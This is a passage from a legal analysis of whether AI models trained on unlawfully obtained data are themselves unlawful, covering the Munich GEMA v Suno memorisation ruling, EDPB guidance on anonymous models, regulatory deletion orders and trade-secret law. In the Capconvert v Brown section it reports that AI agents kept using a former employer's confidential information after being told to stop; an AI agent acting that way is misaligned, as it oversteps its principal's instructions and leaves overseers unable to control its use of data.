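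The court then reasoned from the recordings back to the weights. Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the songs. The judges played the originals and the outputs in court, compared the scores, and found the originals recognisable in all six. Lyrics influence where the stresses fall, but a composer can set the same words as a slow ballad or a fast dance tune, so the prompts had not dictated the music. Chance could not explain matches this long and complex either, so the court concluded that the music must have come from the model.

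Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the results by repeatedly entering the same prompts. The court replied that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, because the weights and probabilities stay the same. Suno also argued that its weights were too small to hold even 1% of the training data. The court called this irrelevant, since GEMA claimed only that the weights held six works. Holding six works is consistent with the capacity estimates for text models.

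GEMA's freedom to pick the best of 352 recordings doesn't explain the similarity, though it is a better objection. If a tune had only four plausible choices for each note, a random tune would match ten given notes in a row about once in a million tries, and the court found that the "Atemlos" recording followed the original's melody and structure from verse to interlude. The court described the match for "Daddy Cool" slightly less strongly, but GEMA had only 28 recordings of that song to choose from.

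### From a memorised song to a legal copy

In GEMA's case against Suno, the Munich Regional Court I held that a memorised song spread across a model's parameters is legally a reproduction. It applied the German courts' definition, which covers any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The court compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound, and to a type of JPEG image in which the information is scattered through the file. GEMA did not have to show which parameters held which song.

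Suno relied on a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that copyright cannot protect the taste of a spreadable cheese, because nobody can identify a taste precisely and objectively. It argued that a song dispersed through the weights is equally hard to identify. The Munich court answered that the precision test decides whether something is a work, and that songs plainly pass it. Suno also said that no "parameter player" exists to play songs from the weights. The court replied that anyone with a screen could hear the songs by using Suno's own generator.

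The judges also said that a copy would exist even if only an expert with full access to the parameters could recover the work. On that view, a filter that stops users from getting a song does not remove the copy from the weights.

The comparison with an MP3 file is imperfect because an MP3 player gives the same recording every time, while Suno's users might need many attempts to get a recognisable "Atemlos". The court relied on this unpredictability when it rejected one of GEMA's claims. Under German law, a company makes a work available to the public if people can reach it at a time of their choosing, and the judges held that a song which might take 176 prompts does not qualify. They did not think reliability mattered to whether a copy exists, because the law covers even unrepeatable copies and the randomness enters only after the network has done its calculation.

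That reasoning is convincing for a song that appears within a few attempts. But the Munich court set no threshold like the one-in-a-thousand threshold Cooper and colleagues used for books, so it is unclear whether a passage that appears once in a million attempts would also be a copy. Okoń questions whether memorisation creates a copy at all, describing it as a "probabilistic, non-perceptible encoding".

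### The text and data mining exception

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive permits copying "lawfully accessible" works for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the rightholder has reserved that use. The user pays nothing and may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Section 44b of the German Copyright Act puts this rule into national law.

The Munich judges divided the life of a model into three phases: building the training set, training, and use. They agreed with Hamburg's higher regional court, which ruled in December 2025, that the exception can apply to AI training. In their view, it allows a developer to copy works to build a training set but does not cover a song that stays in the parameters, because that copy serves no further analysis.

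They justified this by the purpose of the exception. Lawmakers allowed mining without payment because extracting patterns does little harm to authors. But a model that retains the song itself can harm them, and excusing this would leave authors to bear the consequences of a risk that developers create.

In one sentence of the judgment, the court went much further, writing that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works at all. Read literally, this sentence could outlaw unlicensed training of nearly every large model, since they all memorise something. It is also hard to reconcile with the court's view that developers may copy works to prepare for training. The narrower point, that the exception does not excuse the memorised copies, was enough to decide the case.

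Critics think even the narrower point is mistaken. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright blog, treats memorisation as an unintended error in a process that the directive permits. It suggests that if the copies are incidental, anyone who wants to exclude them should prove economic harm to rightholders rather than assume it. But developers have known about memorisation for years and release models anyway, which makes the error harder to excuse as incidental.

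### Lawful access and stream-ripping

Another of the court's reasons for denying Suno the exception did depend on how Suno obtained the songs. Suno had taken them from YouTube by "stream-ripping", which means saving a permanent copy of something a site only lets people play. YouTube tries to prevent this by storing each video's file at a hidden address, separate from the web address where people watch it. A frequently changing algorithm called a "rolling cipher" generates the hidden address, and Suno got around the cipher.

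In the American part of the case, Suno argued that the cipher controls copying rather than access, because anyone can listen to the songs for free. The judges held that, under the German exception, permission to listen did not give Suno lawful access for downloading. It also did not matter that Suno had defeated the cipher, because a law against breaking protections would never apply if it covered only unbreakable ones.

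A pirate library would probably fail the same test. The invented company could not then rely on the exception for any of its 300,000 books, though it might have been free to copy books that their owners had put online without restricting access or reserving their rights. European law therefore gives the source of the data more weight than Judge Alsup or Judge Chhabria did. But losing the exception makes only the copying unlawful. If the model did not memorise a book, the weights contain no copy of it, so its author would have a claim over the training but not over the finished model.

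Location limits even that claim. Copyright is territorial, and a developer that trains in the United States makes its training copies under American law.

### What Suno has to stop doing

The Munich Regional Court I nevertheless ruled on Suno's American training, relying on a German rule that lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer before a single court. It then applied American law and rejected fair use, as Conventus Law reports. Suno had cited *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. GEMA argued that Suno's model had produced copies of the songs instead of something new, and that Suno's music competed directly with them. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had no comparable outputs, so a court could reject Suno's defence without disagreeing with either American judge. American courts do not have to follow a German ruling on fair use.

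The judges barred four kinds of conduct:

- copying the six works in the United States to train a music model
- storing them in Germany as parameters of such a model
- communicating them to the German public by offering the model
- copying and communicating them through the outputs.

Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or, as an alternative, up to six months in prison.

The ban on storage applied because Suno kept its model on servers in Germany to give local users faster service. After the hearing, Suno told the court that it no longer had any weights there. The judges refused to consider this late statement, and said it would not have been enough anyway without a binding promise backed by a penalty. Moving the weights abroad would not solve Suno's problem, because Suno is also barred from offering Germans a model that contains the songs.

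The court did not order Suno to destroy the model. Suno can comply with the ban by removing the six works from the weights, withdrawing the model from Germany or buying a licence, an option the judges mentioned. Suno also owes damages for its infringements in Germany, but only for four of the works. For the other two, "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", GEMA could only ask the court to stop the infringement, because one co-author had not signed an agreement with GEMA.

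The July judgment was not final, and Suno could appeal to the higher regional court in Munich. GEMA can enforce each ban in the meantime if it deposits €150,000 as security against a reversal.

### Advocate General Szpunar's opinion

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) can overrule the Munich court's reading of the directives. Its first case on generative AI came from Budapest, where Like Company, a publisher of Hungarian news sites, sued Google over answers from the Gemini chatbot. The Hungarian court referred four questions, two of them about training. Specialists doubted the reference from the start. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called the connection between the training question and the facts "spurious at best", and the European Copyright Society called the reference "factually murky" and urged caution.

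Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General gives the judges independent advice, which they are free to reject. According to the CJEU's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he rejected the training questions as hypothetical for two reasons. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the special right that EU law gives press publishers covers only "online use" of their publications, which does not include training.

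Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, answered the questions anyway, for completeness. He concludes that using protected works to train a language model involves reproducing them. He discusses the preparation and the training together, and "the trained model in itself" separately. In his view, the text and data mining exception generally permits the use of protected works for training, and the three-step test does not call for a narrower reading. That test is an international rule that confines copyright exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner. He warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

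This is good news for developers but only a limited defeat for GEMA. The Munich judges also accepted that the exception can apply to training, but denied that it excuses a recognisable song left in the weights afterwards. The CJEU's press release does not address that point. If the CJEU follows Szpunar's main advice and declines to answer the training questions, developers will have to wait for another case to settle them.

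Before the opinion appeared, Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, objected to a line of questioning that the Advocate General had pursued at the hearing and argued against treating statistical patterns in weights as copies. His objection is strong for the great majority of training data, from which a model learns only a little about language in general, but weaker for a pattern specific enough to regenerate one song.

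Under the opinion, the source of a text also matters when a chatbot looks it up to answer a question, so a publisher's claim would depend partly on whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall. The Munich court treated the rolling cipher in much the same way.

### Copies under American law

The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is "fixed by any method now known or later developed". People must be able to perceive or reproduce the work from the object, directly or with a machine, and the work must stay there for more than a "transitory" period. A disk that holds the weights of a model that has memorised a novel could meet all these conditions. The definition doesn't require the words to be stored in one place or in a form that a person can read.

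In *The Files are in the Computer*, an article that the Munich judges cited, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it in the legal sense. They consider a work memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. They argue that training creates this copy and a prompt only retrieves it. They do not claim that a model contains everything it was trained on.

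Developers reply that a model can produce a text without containing it, just as a piano can play any song without containing the songs. The comparison fails because a piano needs a player who knows the tune. Whether an output shows that the weights contain a work depends on how much of the work the user supplies. If a user pastes in most of a chapter and the model finishes a sentence, the result is little evidence of what the weights contain. But when Llama 3.1 70B regenerated the first *Harry Potter* novel from its opening words, the rest of the text could only have come from the model.

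An older video game case also helps copyright owners. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the federal appeals court for the western states considered files that described new levels for the game Duke Nukem 3D. The files contained none of the game's artwork and only told the program which pictures to show and where. The court held that they probably infringed anyway, because they described the resulting scenes in exact detail. A file of instructions can therefore infringe without containing any pictures, but the level files produced the same scenes every time, whereas a language model's output often varies.

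The U.S. Copyright Office took a position close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's in its May 2025 report on training. It concluded that the answer depends on whether the model has retained substantial protected expression from the work in question. If it has, people who copy the weights may infringe even if they had no part in the training. The report does not bind the courts.

American judges have disagreed, at the early stages of cases, about whether a model can itself be an infringing copy. In 2023, Judge Chhabria called it "nonsensical" to describe Meta's Llama models themselves as adaptations of the plaintiffs' books. In 2024, in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, Judge William Orrick allowed artists to pursue a claim that Stable Diffusion contained copies of their pictures. Both judges were deciding whether the plaintiffs had alleged enough to continue, so neither had heard evidence about the weights.

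Even if the weights contain a copy, a developer sued in the United States could still rely on fair use, as Anthropic did in *Bartz*. But a developer that publishes its weights cannot filter what other people extract from them, so it would find Judge Alsup's reasoning harder to use. A company that buys or downloads the model would need a fair use defence of its own.

### What the courts disagree about

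The London and Munich rulings conflict less than their results suggest. In London, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's training history was enough to make it an infringing copy, whether or not anyone could recover Getty's photographs from it. In Munich, GEMA proved that a model had output particular songs. The English judge's conclusion rested on the finding that the weights had never stored Getty's pictures, so a claimant who could extract its own photograph from a model would have a different case.

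Such evidence might exist for a few pictures. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), a team led by Nicholas Carlini generated 175 million images with an early version of Stable Diffusion, using captions of the most heavily duplicated pictures in its training data, and found 109 near-copies. Stable Diffusion therefore memorises very little, but the finding about Getty's photographs does not hold for every picture in the training set. A model is much more likely to memorise a famous song that recurs many times in a music company's training data.

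The courts also applied different rules. Getty complained that Stability had imported an unlawful article into the UK, whereas GEMA complained that Suno was storing songs on German servers. No English court has yet had to decide whether copying a model that contains a memorised work reproduces that work.

The English and Munich courts would disagree about the law itself if an English court saw evidence like GEMA's. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith described the weights as the product of patterns and features learned in training. The Munich judges would accept that description and still find a copy, because a sufficiently detailed pattern of a song is enough to reproduce it. Their view is more convincing for works that a model can reproduce at length from a short prompt, since an MP3 file is a copy of a recording even though it contains only numbers describing the sound.

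Even if courts fully accepted the Munich view, most authors in the worked example would have no claim against the model. If the weights held 300 of the pirated novels, the copyright owners of those novels could stop the company from storing the model in Germany until it removed or licensed the novels. The copyright owners of the other 299,700 books could sue over the downloads and the training, but could not claim that the weights are a copy of their work.

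## Personal data collected without a legal basis

European data protection law protects facts about people rather than creative work, so it could apply to a model even if the weights contain no copy of any book. It can apply if somebody can extract a person's details from the model.

### What the GDPR covers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies across the EU, and the UK kept a very similar law after leaving. Personal data is any information relating to a living person who is or could be identified. It doesn't have to be private, so a name in a news report counts, and so does a forum post that someone could trace to its writer. The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and storing data counts as processing it.

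The GDPR requires every controller to have one of six legal bases. Consent is one, but a developer cannot realistically get it from everybody mentioned on the web. Most private developers rely on "legitimate interests" instead. They must have a lawful and clearly stated aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Data about health, political opinions and some other sensitive subjects requires a further exception.

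If a controller processes personal data unlawfully, the person concerned can demand its erasure, and a data protection authority can order erasure even without a request. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, which nobody can link to a person by any means they are reasonably likely to use.

Suppose the invented company took its disputed 30 billion tokens from health forums instead of a pirate library. It copied the posts of 3 million members from behind a login page without a legal basis.

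### Who is running the model, and what is still in it

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. In September 2024 the Irish authority asked it, among other things, whether unlawful training makes the later use of a model unlawful. The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, which guides the national authorities but leaves individual cases to them. The opinion distinguishes three situations.

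Suppose a company unlawfully trains a model on posts from a closed health forum, then runs the model itself while it still contains personal data. The unlawful training can make running the model unlawful too, but not automatically. If an authority orders the company to delete the forum data, the company can no longer process that data in the model. Without such an order, the authority has to look at the circumstances, including whether training and deployment serve separate purposes. If the company relies on legitimate interests to run the model, the unlawful training counts against it when those interests are weighed against the rights of the forum's members. The members are also unlikely to have expected anyone to build a chatbot on their posts.

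A company that deploys someone else's model is responsible for its own processing, and it must check the model's history. The EDPB expects it to consider where the data came from, whether any was obtained through a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. Riskier uses call for a more thorough check. For high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act requires the provider to declare that the system complies with data protection law, but the declaration is not conclusive proof.

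The second company in the worked example therefore could not rely on good faith alone. If it had asked sensible questions and received false answers, it would be in a much better position than a buyer that asked nothing, but it would probably still have to reconsider its legal basis once it learned the truth. The Austrian court took a similar approach in the CRIF case, where it examined each company's own conduct.

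The outcome is different if the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR then does not apply to operating the model, and the EDPB concludes that the earlier illegality should not affect its use, even by the company that broke the law. Anonymity is therefore the clearest way to remove the taint under European data protection law, although an authority could still fine the company for collecting the posts.

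Authorities can also order a company to delete a model. The EDPB lists this measure after fines, temporary limits on processing and deletion of the unlawful part of the dataset. Any order must be proportionate to the risks, the gravity of the infringement and the amount of personal data involved, and authorities must consider its cost and technical feasibility. They may also consider whether retraining would be enough.

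The opinion refers back to these powers when it discusses anonymous models, so an authority might be able to order the deletion of even an anonymous model in response to the unlawful training. Such an order would be hard to justify as proportionate. It would take away what the developer gained without protecting the forum's members, since nobody could learn anything about them from the model.

National law can be stricter. The EDPB cites an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules. The provision applies to data, so it probably would not cover a model that no longer contained any.

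### When a model counts as anonymous

Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood is "insignificant" that someone will extract personal data about any person in its training data directly from the model, or that a user will obtain such data through prompts, whether on purpose or by accident. The EDPB does not give a number for "insignificant".

This standard is demanding because it applies to every person in the training data. If users could easily get the model to reveal the details of 30 forum members, the model would not be anonymous, even if nothing about the other 2,999,970 could be retrieved. Running it would then require a legal basis, although only those 30 people would have data in it to erase.

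Authorities must consider what an attacker could realistically do, given the training data, the cost and time of an attack, other available information, and current and future technology. A model with published weights needs tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use. Filters on a chatbot's answers are not enough if outsiders can access the weights directly. The EDPB also says that some models cannot be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

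In July 2026 the EDPB adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which explain anonymity in more detail. They include a test that closely resembles computer scientists' measure of influence. Suppose a user asks about a forum member named John Smith, and the model answers that he has diabetes. A tester can compare the model with one trained on the same data without his posts to see whether the answer depends on them. If both models give the same answer equally readily, it comes from patterns in the wider population rather than from his posts.

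Few developers could afford to retrain a large model for every person who complains. The EDPB would prefer them to trace how the model reached the answer, but this is rarely possible either. As a last resort, it accepts evidence that the same answer could have come from general knowledge.

The draft also makes anonymity a less reliable defence. The same information can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another who has better means of identifying people. If identification becomes easier, anonymous data can become personal again, and its holder is then accountable for processing it. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification attacks easier. A developer that relied on anonymity to escape the consequences of unlawful training would therefore have to keep testing its model as extraction methods improved.

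### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

Five months before the opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that large language models store no personal data. On that view, a company can store a model without processing personal data, and nobody can demand erasure from the weights. Only the developer is responsible for unlawful training, which does not affect companies that deploy the model. The GDPR still applies to the training and to users' inputs and the model's outputs.

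The paper's main argument is about tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The name "Mia Müller" becomes fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model processes these along with numbers that represent how such fragments tend to follow one another, and does not store the name itself. The EU's Court of Justice has treated vehicle identification numbers and internet addresses as personal data, but each of those identifies a particular car or device. HmbBfDI argued that a token does not identify anyone, and that training turns personal details into general patterns.

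This fairly describes what happens to most training text, but not necessarily to the rest. Any text file also consists of small units that mean nothing on their own, and their order carries the information. A model that reliably continues "Mia Müller lives at" with her real address has kept that order. The EDPB took this view too, writing that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded so that the connection is not apparent. The Munich judges later reasoned similarly about songs.

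Under EU case law, information is not personal if identifying someone would take disproportionate effort or require illegal means. In response to the evidence on memorisation, HmbBfDI argued that extraction attacks might require both. It said that the attacks take expertise, that the attacker needs the training data to confirm that a result is real, and that defeating a safeguard may break German law. One research team had spent only $200 on its queries, but HmbBfDI objected that this figure left out the researchers' time and the nine terabytes of text they used for checking.

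The objection about effort is weaker than it was in 2024. Ahmed and colleagues got two commercial chatbots to reproduce long stretches of a novel just by asking, and anyone can run an open-weight model without a provider's safeguards. Checking a result against the training data matters to a researcher, but a stalker can check an address by going there. The 2026 draft on anonymisation also covers illegal means. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, except where evidence shows a concrete risk that they won't.

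Other specialists take intermediate positions. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data*, by a Swiss law firm, treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on which prompts people are likely to use in a given application. The data protection authority in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, told providers to assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data from a system's output, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. Both approaches fit the evidence better than a general rule. The weights of any large model almost certainly contain information about a politician whose biography appears on thousands of pages, but probably not about a forum member who posted a few times under a nickname.

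### New guidelines and a proposed reform

The EDPB adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) on the same day as its draft on anonymisation, and the scraping draft was open for public comment until 30 October. Under the draft, a developer that reuses a dataset scraped by somebody else needs its own legal basis, so it cannot shift responsibility to the supplier. A website's failure to block scrapers does not count as its users' consent.

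The guidelines also give examples of when a company can and cannot rely on legitimate interests. A company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no safeguards against misuse, cannot. A developer of a text model generally can if it uses only freely accessible pages that people clearly made public, leaves out copyright works whose owners have objected to text and data mining, and takes steps against memorisation. The invented company would fall well short of these conditions, since it took health data from behind a login.

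The EDPB acknowledges that a developer cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model, and treats this as one of the main consequences for the people concerned. That makes the collection harder to justify. But the guidelines are more lenient about sensitive data that a developer collects despite trying to avoid it. In conditions similar to those of a search engine, the developer may be able to continue if it filters its sources, deletes the sensitive data it finds in the dataset and blocks such data from the model's answers. The developer should also consider unlearning, which the board regards as a possible future alternative to filters or retraining.

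Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes this candour but criticises the board for not always adjusting its requirements to match. The criticism is reasonable, because a filter that leaves the data in the weights is an odd substitute for erasure.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would go further in the same direction. It would state in the GDPR that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, though developers would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights. It would also allow for leftover sensitive data in datasets and models. A developer that found such data would have to remove it unless this took disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model. In that case, the developer could keep the model if it prevented the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.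 Under that rule, a developer that collected sensitive data by accident would rarely lose its model. The forum case would be different, because the company took health data deliberately.

### The Korean order against Alipay

The clearest order against a model came from South Korea. In January 2025 its data protection regulator told the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely customers were to have enough money for purchases in Apple's App Store (PIPC, 2025). In 2018 Kakao Pay, a Korean payment app, had sent Alipay details of about 16 million users to build the model, including their account balances and recent payments. From 2019 to 2024 it sent further data daily, eventually covering some 40 million people. Kakao Pay did not have proper consent, and the data included Android users, who were not App Store customers.

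PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) and Apple 2.4 billion won. It justified the order against Alipay as dealing with the "root cause" of the violations, since the model was based on data that Kakao Pay had unlawfully provided and sent abroad. This comes close to a finding of taint, because the order burdened a company that had received the data from somebody else. But Alipay was not an innocent buyer, since it had built the model from that data and updated it with each day's delivery. A regulator would find it harder to justify destroying a general language model in which unlawfully collected data made up 0.2% of the training text.

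The announced order covered the model and did not mention the underlying data. Neither Alipay nor the regulator appears to have said publicly whether the model was destroyed. Kakao Pay challenged the sanctions against it, and Edaily reports that the Seoul Administrative Court ruled against the company. According to Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*, Kakao Pay was considering an appeal.

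### Clearview AI

European authorities have mostly ordered companies to delete data. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the web and converted each face into a numerical template so that police could search for a match. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million and ordered it to delete its data on people in their countries. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and ordered it to stop its violations.

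These orders covered the photographs and templates but not the face recognition software that produced the templates. The US Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, has ordered other companies to delete such algorithms as well. Clearview does not appear to have obeyed the European orders. It argued that it had no business in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it. In 2023 France added a €5.2 million penalty because the company had sent no proof of compliance.

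In Britain, the regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal overturned that decision because it found the regulator lacked jurisdiction, but in October 2025 a higher tribunal sided with the regulator and sent the case back. An order to delete a model would be just as hard to enforce as an order to delete data if the company had no staff or assets in the country.

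### OpenAI in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data in March 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about a month later, after making changes. The Garante's final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), found among other things that OpenAI had trained its models without identifying a legal basis. The Garante imposed a €15 million fine and a six-month public information campaign, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). OpenAI did not have to delete its training data or its models.

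According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, so OpenAI no longer has to comply with it. The court held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland's authority, and did not consider whether the training was lawful. Under the GDPR, a company established in one EU country generally answers to that country's authority for its activities across the EU. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision.

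ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. If it does, it will have to decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training and, if not, which of the measures in Opinion 28/2024 would be proportionate.

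## Trade secrets and products that benefit from them

Confidential business records have their own legal protection, whether or not they name anyone. Under European law, selling a product can be unlawful because of how much it benefited from someone else's trade secret, even if nobody could recover the secret from the product. This rule could apply to a model trained on stolen records, and it comes closer to treating the model as tainted than anything in copyright or data protection law.

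The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) defines a trade secret as information that people in the field do not generally know and cannot readily get, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. A novel on sale in bookshops does not qualify, but source code, customer records and unpublished test results can. So can a collection of public documents if nobody else has easy access to the same collection. The holder has no monopoly on the information, because other people may discover it independently or learn it by studying a product they lawfully own. This complicates any claim over distillation. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* considers such claims under American law.

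### The infringing-goods rule

Under the directive, goods are "infringing" if their "design, characteristics, functioning, production process or marketing" "significantly benefits from trade secrets unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed". A chair made on a machine built from stolen drawings could qualify, although nobody could work out the drawings from the chair. Similarly, the owner of stolen training data needs evidence that the data influenced the model, but doesn't need to show that the weights have memorised any of it.

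Using a trade secret in breach of a contract that limits its use is unlawful, even if the secret was not stolen. A developer that licensed secret data but trained a model on it without permission could therefore produce infringing goods.

"Significantly" sets a threshold that the FTC's "in whole or in part" orders lack, but the directive gives no percentage. Its preamble mentions a significant impact on the quality, value or price of the goods, or on the cost, ease or speed of making or marketing them. A secret that saved a developer a year of work might therefore count even if it did not improve the finished model.

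A person acts unlawfully by making, offering, selling, importing or exporting infringing goods, or by storing them for one of those purposes, if the person knew or ought to have known about the unlawful use of the secret. The rule does not cover merely using the goods, so a law firm that ran an infringing model only for its own research would probably not break it, unless the firm was also using the secret itself.

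### Bans, recalls and destruction

A court can forbid an infringer to use the secret and to make or sell infringing goods. It can also order the infringer to recall the goods, withdraw them from the market, remove whatever makes them infringing, or destroy them. Before trial, it can impose a temporary ban or let the defendant continue if it provides a financial guarantee.

All these measures must be proportionate. Judges consider the value of the secret, how badly the infringer behaved, and how an order would affect both sides and others, such as customers. The preamble says that destruction isn't always necessary if another option is viable, such as "depriving the good of its infringing quality". A developer would have a strong argument against destruction if it could remove what the records contributed and keep the rest of the model.

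A court can limit how long a ban lasts, but the ban should last long enough to cancel the commercial advantage that came from the secret. A court also cannot enforce a ban against someone if the information has become public through no fault of theirs. If a developer published the weights of a model from which anyone could extract the stolen records, the records might stop being secret. The developer would remain bound because it caused the leak, but people who later downloaded the model might not be.

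### Are weights goods?

The directive does not define "goods", and no court appears to have decided whether the word covers a model's weights. The closest guidance is *The Software Incubator v Computer Associates* (2021), a dispute over a sales agent's compensation in which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a different directive. The court held that software supplied by download under a permanent licence can be goods, because it has a commercial value and people can trade it. Weights that one company sells to another as a file fit that description well. Germany's trade secrets statute avoids some of the difficulty by using the word "product".

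A chatbot that customers reach over the internet is a harder case, because the developer sells a service and keeps the model file. The directive allows courts to stop people using a secret to provide services, but the secret's owner would have to show that running the model uses the secret. This is more difficult than showing that the model benefited from the secret during training.

### Learning of the theft later

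Suppose the invented company's disputed 30 billion tokens were stolen business records, and the second company bought the model for $100 million in good faith. At first, the second company can lawfully offer the model to its own customers. If the owner of the records then sends it convincing evidence of the theft, the company knows about the theft, and selling further copies becomes unlawful. The burden therefore binds an innocent buyer, but only after the buyer has learned of the theft or should have.

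Unlike the musician who bought a stolen violin, people who acted in good faith may be able to keep what they have under the directive. A court can let them pay compensation instead of imposing a ban if the ban would cause them disproportionate harm and money would reasonably satisfy the owner. The compensation cannot exceed the licence fees they would have owed for the period in which the owner could have stopped them. If a licence for the records would have cost $2 million a year and a court could have imposed a three-year ban, the second company would pay at most $6 million and keep its model.

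### Use and head starts in American law

The main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, makes people liable for acquiring, disclosing or using a secret if they knew or had reason to know that somebody had obtained it improperly. It has no category of infringing goods. American courts often interpret "use" broadly, to include relying on a secret to speed up research, so training a model on stolen records would probably count as use.

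Running a finished model might not count as using the trade secrets in its training data. In *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010), Intel had bought finished software from a supplier accused of building it with Silvaco's secret source code, which Intel had never seen. A California appeals court held that running the program did not use the secret, just as a person who eats a pie does not use the recipe, even if the diner knows that the baker is accused of stealing it. A company that buys a model trained on stolen records is in much the same position as Intel, unless it can extract the records by prompting. European law would probably reach the same result for a company that only runs the product, but one that kept selling it after learning of the theft could be liable.

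American injunctions often last only as long as the head start gained from the secret, an approach the court also accepted in *Integrated Cash Management*. In *Lamb-Weston v. McCain Foods* (1991), a dispute over a spiral blade for cutting curly fries, a federal appeals court upheld an eight-month ban to cancel the advantage McCain had gained from its competitor's secrets. By the same reasoning, a court might ban sales of a model for some months rather than permanently.

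Courts have gone further when a secret was inseparable from the product. In *General Electric v. Sung* (1994), a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a Korean manufacturer from making a type of industrial diamond for seven years. General Electric's secrets were so entangled with the manufacturer's process that just ordering it to stop using them would not have worked. This precedent could help a plaintiff who wants a whole model banned, since a developer cannot run the weights without whatever the stolen data contributed. But the secrets in *Sung* concerned how to make the diamonds at all, whereas the records in the worked example are 0.2% of the training text.

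An innocent buyer can ask to pay a royalty instead. The Defend Trade Secrets Act allows this in "exceptional circumstances", and the uniform law that most American states have adopted gives the example of someone who made a costly commitment before learning of the theft. The second company's $100 million purchase fits that description.

The closest American equivalent to the infringing-goods rule concerns imports. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld an International Trade Commission order barring railway wheels that a Chinese company had made with a stolen process. The same court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission can bar only physical articles, so it could not stop digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan to Texas. A company could therefore probably transmit a model's weights into the United States without risking this kind of import ban.

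### Suits over confidential data and code

The broadest recent order came in a case between Capconvert, a search marketing agency, and Benjamin Brown, a former employee who had founded a competitor called Signyl. Capconvert alleged that Brown had used its confidential information to develop Signyl's machine learning models. A federal court in California issued a temporary restraining order barring Brown and Signyl from using the information or any bot "developed, trained, or prompted" with it, according to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026).

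Under that wording, a bot's history is enough to ban it, even if the bot did not benefit significantly. In July 2026 a magistrate judge found that Brown and Signyl had violated the order. Brown admitted that his AI agents had continued to use Capconvert's information but said he had told them to stop. The judge held that Brown was not allowed to use any agent that had previously used the information.

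The ruling is weaker evidence for taint than its wording suggests. Brown's agents still had access to Capconvert's files, so the judge did not have to consider a model that had learned from the files and then lost access to them. The court had also not reached a final decision on whether Brown took any trade secrets. And a ban disrupted little, because Signyl was a few months old and had no clients. Tushnet (2026), in *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets*, quotes the court's question when it granted a longer injunction in May: "just how much would a preliminary injunction shut down?" A judge would have to think harder before shutting down a $100 million model.

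Fastcase's suit against Alexi is more directly about training data. The complaint alleges that Alexi misappropriated a trade secret in Fastcase's database of court decisions by "extracting the economic value" of the collection. The decisions are public, so any secret must be in how Fastcase selected and organised them. LawNext's *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025) reports that Fastcase also says Alexi's lawyers admitted using the database as "training data".

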